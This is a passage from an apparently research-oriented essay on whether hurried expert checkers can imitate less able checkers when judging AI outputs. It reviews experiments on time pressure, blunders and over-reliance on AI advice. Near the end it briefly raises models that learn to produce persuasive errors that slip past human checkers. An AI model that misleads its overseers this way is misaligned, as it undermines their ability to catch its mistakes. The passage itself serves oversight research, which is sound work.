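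The predictions for a single position come from the 25 positions in which players had blundered more than 500 times. In these positions, ratings predicted blunders better than time did, and adding time to ratings gained only one point. This may be partly because the blunder rate rose sharply as the clock approached zero but was nearly flat once a player had more than about ten seconds left. So, at least in these simple positions, a deadline has to be severe before it harms play anywhere near as much as low skill does.

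Extra time reduced blunders proportionally more for higher-rated players, as one would expect if weaker players often don't know what to look for. Accuracy would then improve less with time for weak players than for strong ones, even if the two groups were equally accurate at some deadline.

In a few positions, a deadline is an especially poor substitute for low skill. Anderson and colleagues expected stronger players to blunder less in every position, but in several of the most common ones the stronger players blundered more. A deadline would have to make strong players blunder less to imitate weak players there. In other positions, skill made no difference, so a deadline that caused extra blunders would make strong players worse than the weak players they were meant to imitate.

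An analyst could use the same records to run a version of the matched test. They would choose rating and time bands in which strong players with a few seconds left blunder as often overall as weaker players with over a minute, then compare the two groups position by position. Some positions occur thousands of times, so there may be enough data. Anderson and colleagues did not make this comparison.

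This comparison would have weaknesses. Players weren't randomly assigned their remaining time, and someone may have only five seconds left because they struggled earlier in the game. Even the unhurried players were playing very fast chess. Choosing a move is also a different task from checking someone else's work, although both involve spotting mistakes that look fine.

### A fast answer, then a considered one

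Psychologists can see the effect of hurry more directly by asking the same person for an immediate answer and then a considered one. Bago and De Neys (2017) did this in *Fast logic?*, in four experiments with 419 people, to find out whether people who solve a tricky problem correctly usually start with the tempting wrong answer and then correct it.

In one kind of problem, a sample contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and the problem describes one member as strong. This person is still more likely to be an engineer, but the word "strong" suggests a boxer. The other kind asks whether a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, all flowers need water and roses need water, but it doesn't follow that roses are flowers, even though that is true.

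In two of the experiments, people had three seconds for their first answer. Bago and De Neys chose that limit by having 52 other people read the problems and click on an answer without trying to solve anything, which took just under three seconds on average. Two experiments also made people memorise a pattern of dots while they gave their first answer, to occupy the part of the mind that careful reasoning needs. Everyone then saw the problem again and could take as long as they wanted. Across the four experiments, the results for problems with a tempting wrong answer were:

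| | Engineers and boxers | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong both times | 56.7% | 48.1% |

When people's final answer was right, their immediate answer had also been right 74.8% of the time on the first kind of problem and 87.6% of the time on the second. Neither the deadline nor the dots made immediate correct answers less common. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) describes the same pattern in later research, where time pressure and mental load reduced careful answers only slightly.

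In the table, about 85% of the wrong first answers to the engineer problems were still wrong after unlimited thought, as were 89% of those to the logic problems. So on these puzzles, hurried people mostly made mistakes they would have made anyway. A deadline has to produce this kind of overlap to imitate a less able judge.

The mistakes overlapped largely because the deadline had so little effect on accuracy. On the engineer problems, about 33% of people's first answers and 40% of their final ones were right. On the logic problems, the figures were about 46% and 48%. A three-second limit therefore did little to turn good judges into weak ones. The overlap might be much smaller with a deadline harsh enough to halve people's accuracy.

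Two features of the experiments probably make hasty and considered answers look more alike than they are. People may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given. Also, in the two experiments with a deadline, Bago and De Neys discarded the trials in which people missed it (12% and 6%), and those may have been the trials where people needed to think.

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (2022) found a clearer increase in errors under time pressure. It tested two versions of the same method, with about 400 people in all, against a comparison group that answered without time pressure. Hurried first answers contained more errors than the comparison group's, and people made fewer errors after reflecting. Their final answers were as good as the comparison group's in one version but still contained more errors in the other, so answering early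 may sometimes lead to more errors even after the time pressure ends.

The puzzles were also short. The first two sentences appeared for two seconds each before the three-second clock started, so people had time to read everything. Most deadlines for checking AI outputs reduce reading time as well as thinking time. A checker who never reaches the line with the error will miss it, however good her instincts are, and the puzzle experiments contain no mistakes of this kind.

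### Accepting the AI's answer

A checker who is short of time or knowledge can just agree with the AI. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people do this less when they have more time. In the study, 47 online workers used ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether the student would pass a class. The workers practised on 15 students, were told that an AI model was 85% accurate, and then made 36 predictions while seeing the model's prediction.

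For eight of these students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, creating errors that a trained worker had a fair chance of noticing. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in randomly ordered blocks. They could not move on before the time was up, so nobody gained anything by answering early.

Workers wrongly accepted 52% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25 seconds. The real improvement could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

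On the other 28 students, workers disagreed with the model only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. Rastogi and colleagues report that 58.3% of all the predictions they showed (21 out of 36) were correct, which leaves seven errors among these 28. Even if every disagreement had been over one of those seven, workers would have caught only about 40% of them.

So the same people, under the same four time limits, accepted two kinds of wrong answer. More time helped them reject errors that conflicted with what they had learned in practice, but not errors where their knowledge gave them no advantage over the model. A 10-second limit would make a worker accept more of the reversed predictions, but an experimenter would learn little from it about the others. The comparison is an imperfect guide to low skill, because some of the seven students may have passed or failed for reasons nobody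 could have predicted from ten facts.

Timers can also change which mistakes people make while leaving their scores almost the same. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles that involved prescribing medicines to sick aliens. The best medicine in each puzzle earned full marks, and the second-best earned half. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%.

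In the larger of their two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. The timer for each puzzle counted down from 60 seconds and turned red, but people could carry on. It still roughly halved the time that some groups took:

| | Score | Time per puzzle | Faulty advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once, no timers | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
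| Advice shown at once, timers | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Advice after own answer, no timers | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| Advice after own answer, timers | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |
| No advice, no timers | 66% | 86 seconds | – |
| No advice, timers | 51% | 44 seconds | – |

Among people who saw the advice at once, timers lowered the average score by only three points, but people followed faulty advice, which includes recommendations of second-best medicines, much more often. Their scores held up because the AI was usually right. Without advice, timers lowered the average score by 15 points. An experimenter who matched a hurried group to another group only on its average score of 74% would know very little about which puzzles the hurried people got wrong.

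The effect of timers on reliance is not firmly established. In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Those who always saw the advice immediately followed faulty advice 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, a difference that could easily be chance. After a block with timers, people kept working fast in the block without them, which would have hidden part of any effect. Experimenters who give each checker several deadlines should watch for the same habit.

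Time pressure can also make people rely on an AI less. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Cutting the time for this second step usually reduced reliance. Both results make sense if people in a hurry tend to stay with the answer they already have, whether it is the AI's or their own. Whether checkers answer before or after seeing the AI's answer may therefore determine what mistakes a deadline produces.

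Time had nearly opposite effects in two of these studies. Rastogi and colleagues' workers had learned enough to spot the reversed predictions, and they rejected more of these when given extra seconds. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers knew little law or surgery, and 20 minutes of research made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. The tasks differ in too many ways to treat this as an experiment on skill. But if the pattern holds, a hurried expert and an unhurried novice who accept the same wrong answer could respond quite differently to another ten minutes.

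### What the two groups may have in common

The best case for using deadlines is that it may not matter why someone can't follow an argument. A novice doesn't understand the solution, and a hurried expert hasn't had time to work through it, so both have to judge by what they can see at a glance. That might be fluent writing, a confident tone, a final number about the right size, or the AI's record of usually being right. If the two groups use the same cues, they will accept the same wrong answers.

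Some evidence suggests that hurried checkers make the same mistakes as less able ones. Swaroop and colleagues found in one experiment that timers made people follow faulty advice more often, and they cite findings that medical staff with less experience in a field trust AI more. The tempting answers in the puzzle experiments fooled most people with or without a deadline. In chess, the same positions were dangerous for players of every strength. A developer who mainly wants to know whether an AI's answers are persuasive at first sight might learn much the same from either group.

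However, a hurried expert can spot errors at a glance that a novice would miss. Someone who works with percentages every day knows without reasoning it out that two cuts of 20% don't make 40%, so a deadline won't stop her from noticing. Bago and De Neys found many right answers of this kind, which people gave within three seconds and kept after thinking for as long as they liked. This is why the hurried group in the invented example catches 45 of the 50 wrong modelling steps. Experts can use much of what they know quickly, and a deadline mainly takes away the slow parts of checking, such as reading to the end, redoing a sum or looking up a source.

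A deadline is most likely to produce the mistakes less able checkers make when the slow parts of the task are also the parts those checkers do badly. Keeping track of eight quantities through a long word problem may be an example, because it takes everyone time and some people can't do it at all. Using hurried checkers in place of less able ones is likely to fail when experts recognise an error on sight, or when the only obstacle is the length of the text.

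An experimenter can remove some of the effect of length with a method from the puzzle experiments. She could time people as they read each output without judging it, then give checkers that long to read and decide. A 300-word solution would then get more time than a 60-word one, and checkers would no longer miss a slip just because it was near the end. But this limit would be wrong for predicting how busy reviewers will do, because it removes any penalty for length. It might also leave good checkers almost as accurate as before, as the three-second limit did, and she would then have to find less able people.

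### Where the test solutions could come from

The matched test needs wrong solutions with known errors, so that the experimenter can sort the errors by type and by how far into the text they appear. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides several collections in medicine, maths, science, programming, law and Lojban, with the errors marked by experts.

One collection has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to questions from GPQA, with the flawed ones written by experts. A physicist with two minutes and a biologist with an afternoon could both check the physics solutions, to see whether they make the same mistakes. Another collection has 212 solutions to surgery questions, each about eleven sentences long, and clinicians marked the individual sentences as correct or flawed. An experimenter could use those marks to see whether surgeons with a deadline miss the errors in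 the last few sentences, while medical students without one miss the errors that only someone who knows anatomy would notice.

The comparison is meaningful only if the skilled group is good at the task without a deadline. The surgery collection looks suitable, because a majority vote of three clinicians identified the right error in 85% of the flawed sentences in a small sample. A collection of medical exam questions looks less suitable. The researchers picked questions that models got wrong, and a single clinician correctly described the error in only 34% of the flawed solutions, compared with 80% for the best AI model they tested.

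These collections also let an experimenter check whether people reject a solution for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* reports that noticing a flaw and identifying it are different skills in AI models. GPT-4o told flawed GPQA solutions from correct ones about as well as some other models did, but it was worse at identifying the flaw. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for a wrong reason. Human experts identified the problem in 26% of these and the best model in 40%, although the experts may have disagreed partly because some items were ambiguous.

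Hurried experts and unhurried novices might differ in the same way. An expert who rejects a solution after 30 seconds may sense that something is wrong without having found it, while a novice may reject it because of a harmless phrase she didn't understand. If the experimenter recorded only their verdicts, the two rejections would look the same.

The errors in these collections may not resemble those of a model that has learned to persuade people. Experts wrote some of them, and models produced others on request. To test deadlines on persuasive errors, an experimenter could reuse outputs from the earlier studies. She could show the 45-second study's maths solutions, with no time limit, to adults who struggle with word problems, and compare their verdicts with those of the hurried contractors. She would need Kirchner and colleagues' record of each verdict. If her new group's accuracy didn't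 match the contractors', she would also have to run the hurried condition again with a different limit.
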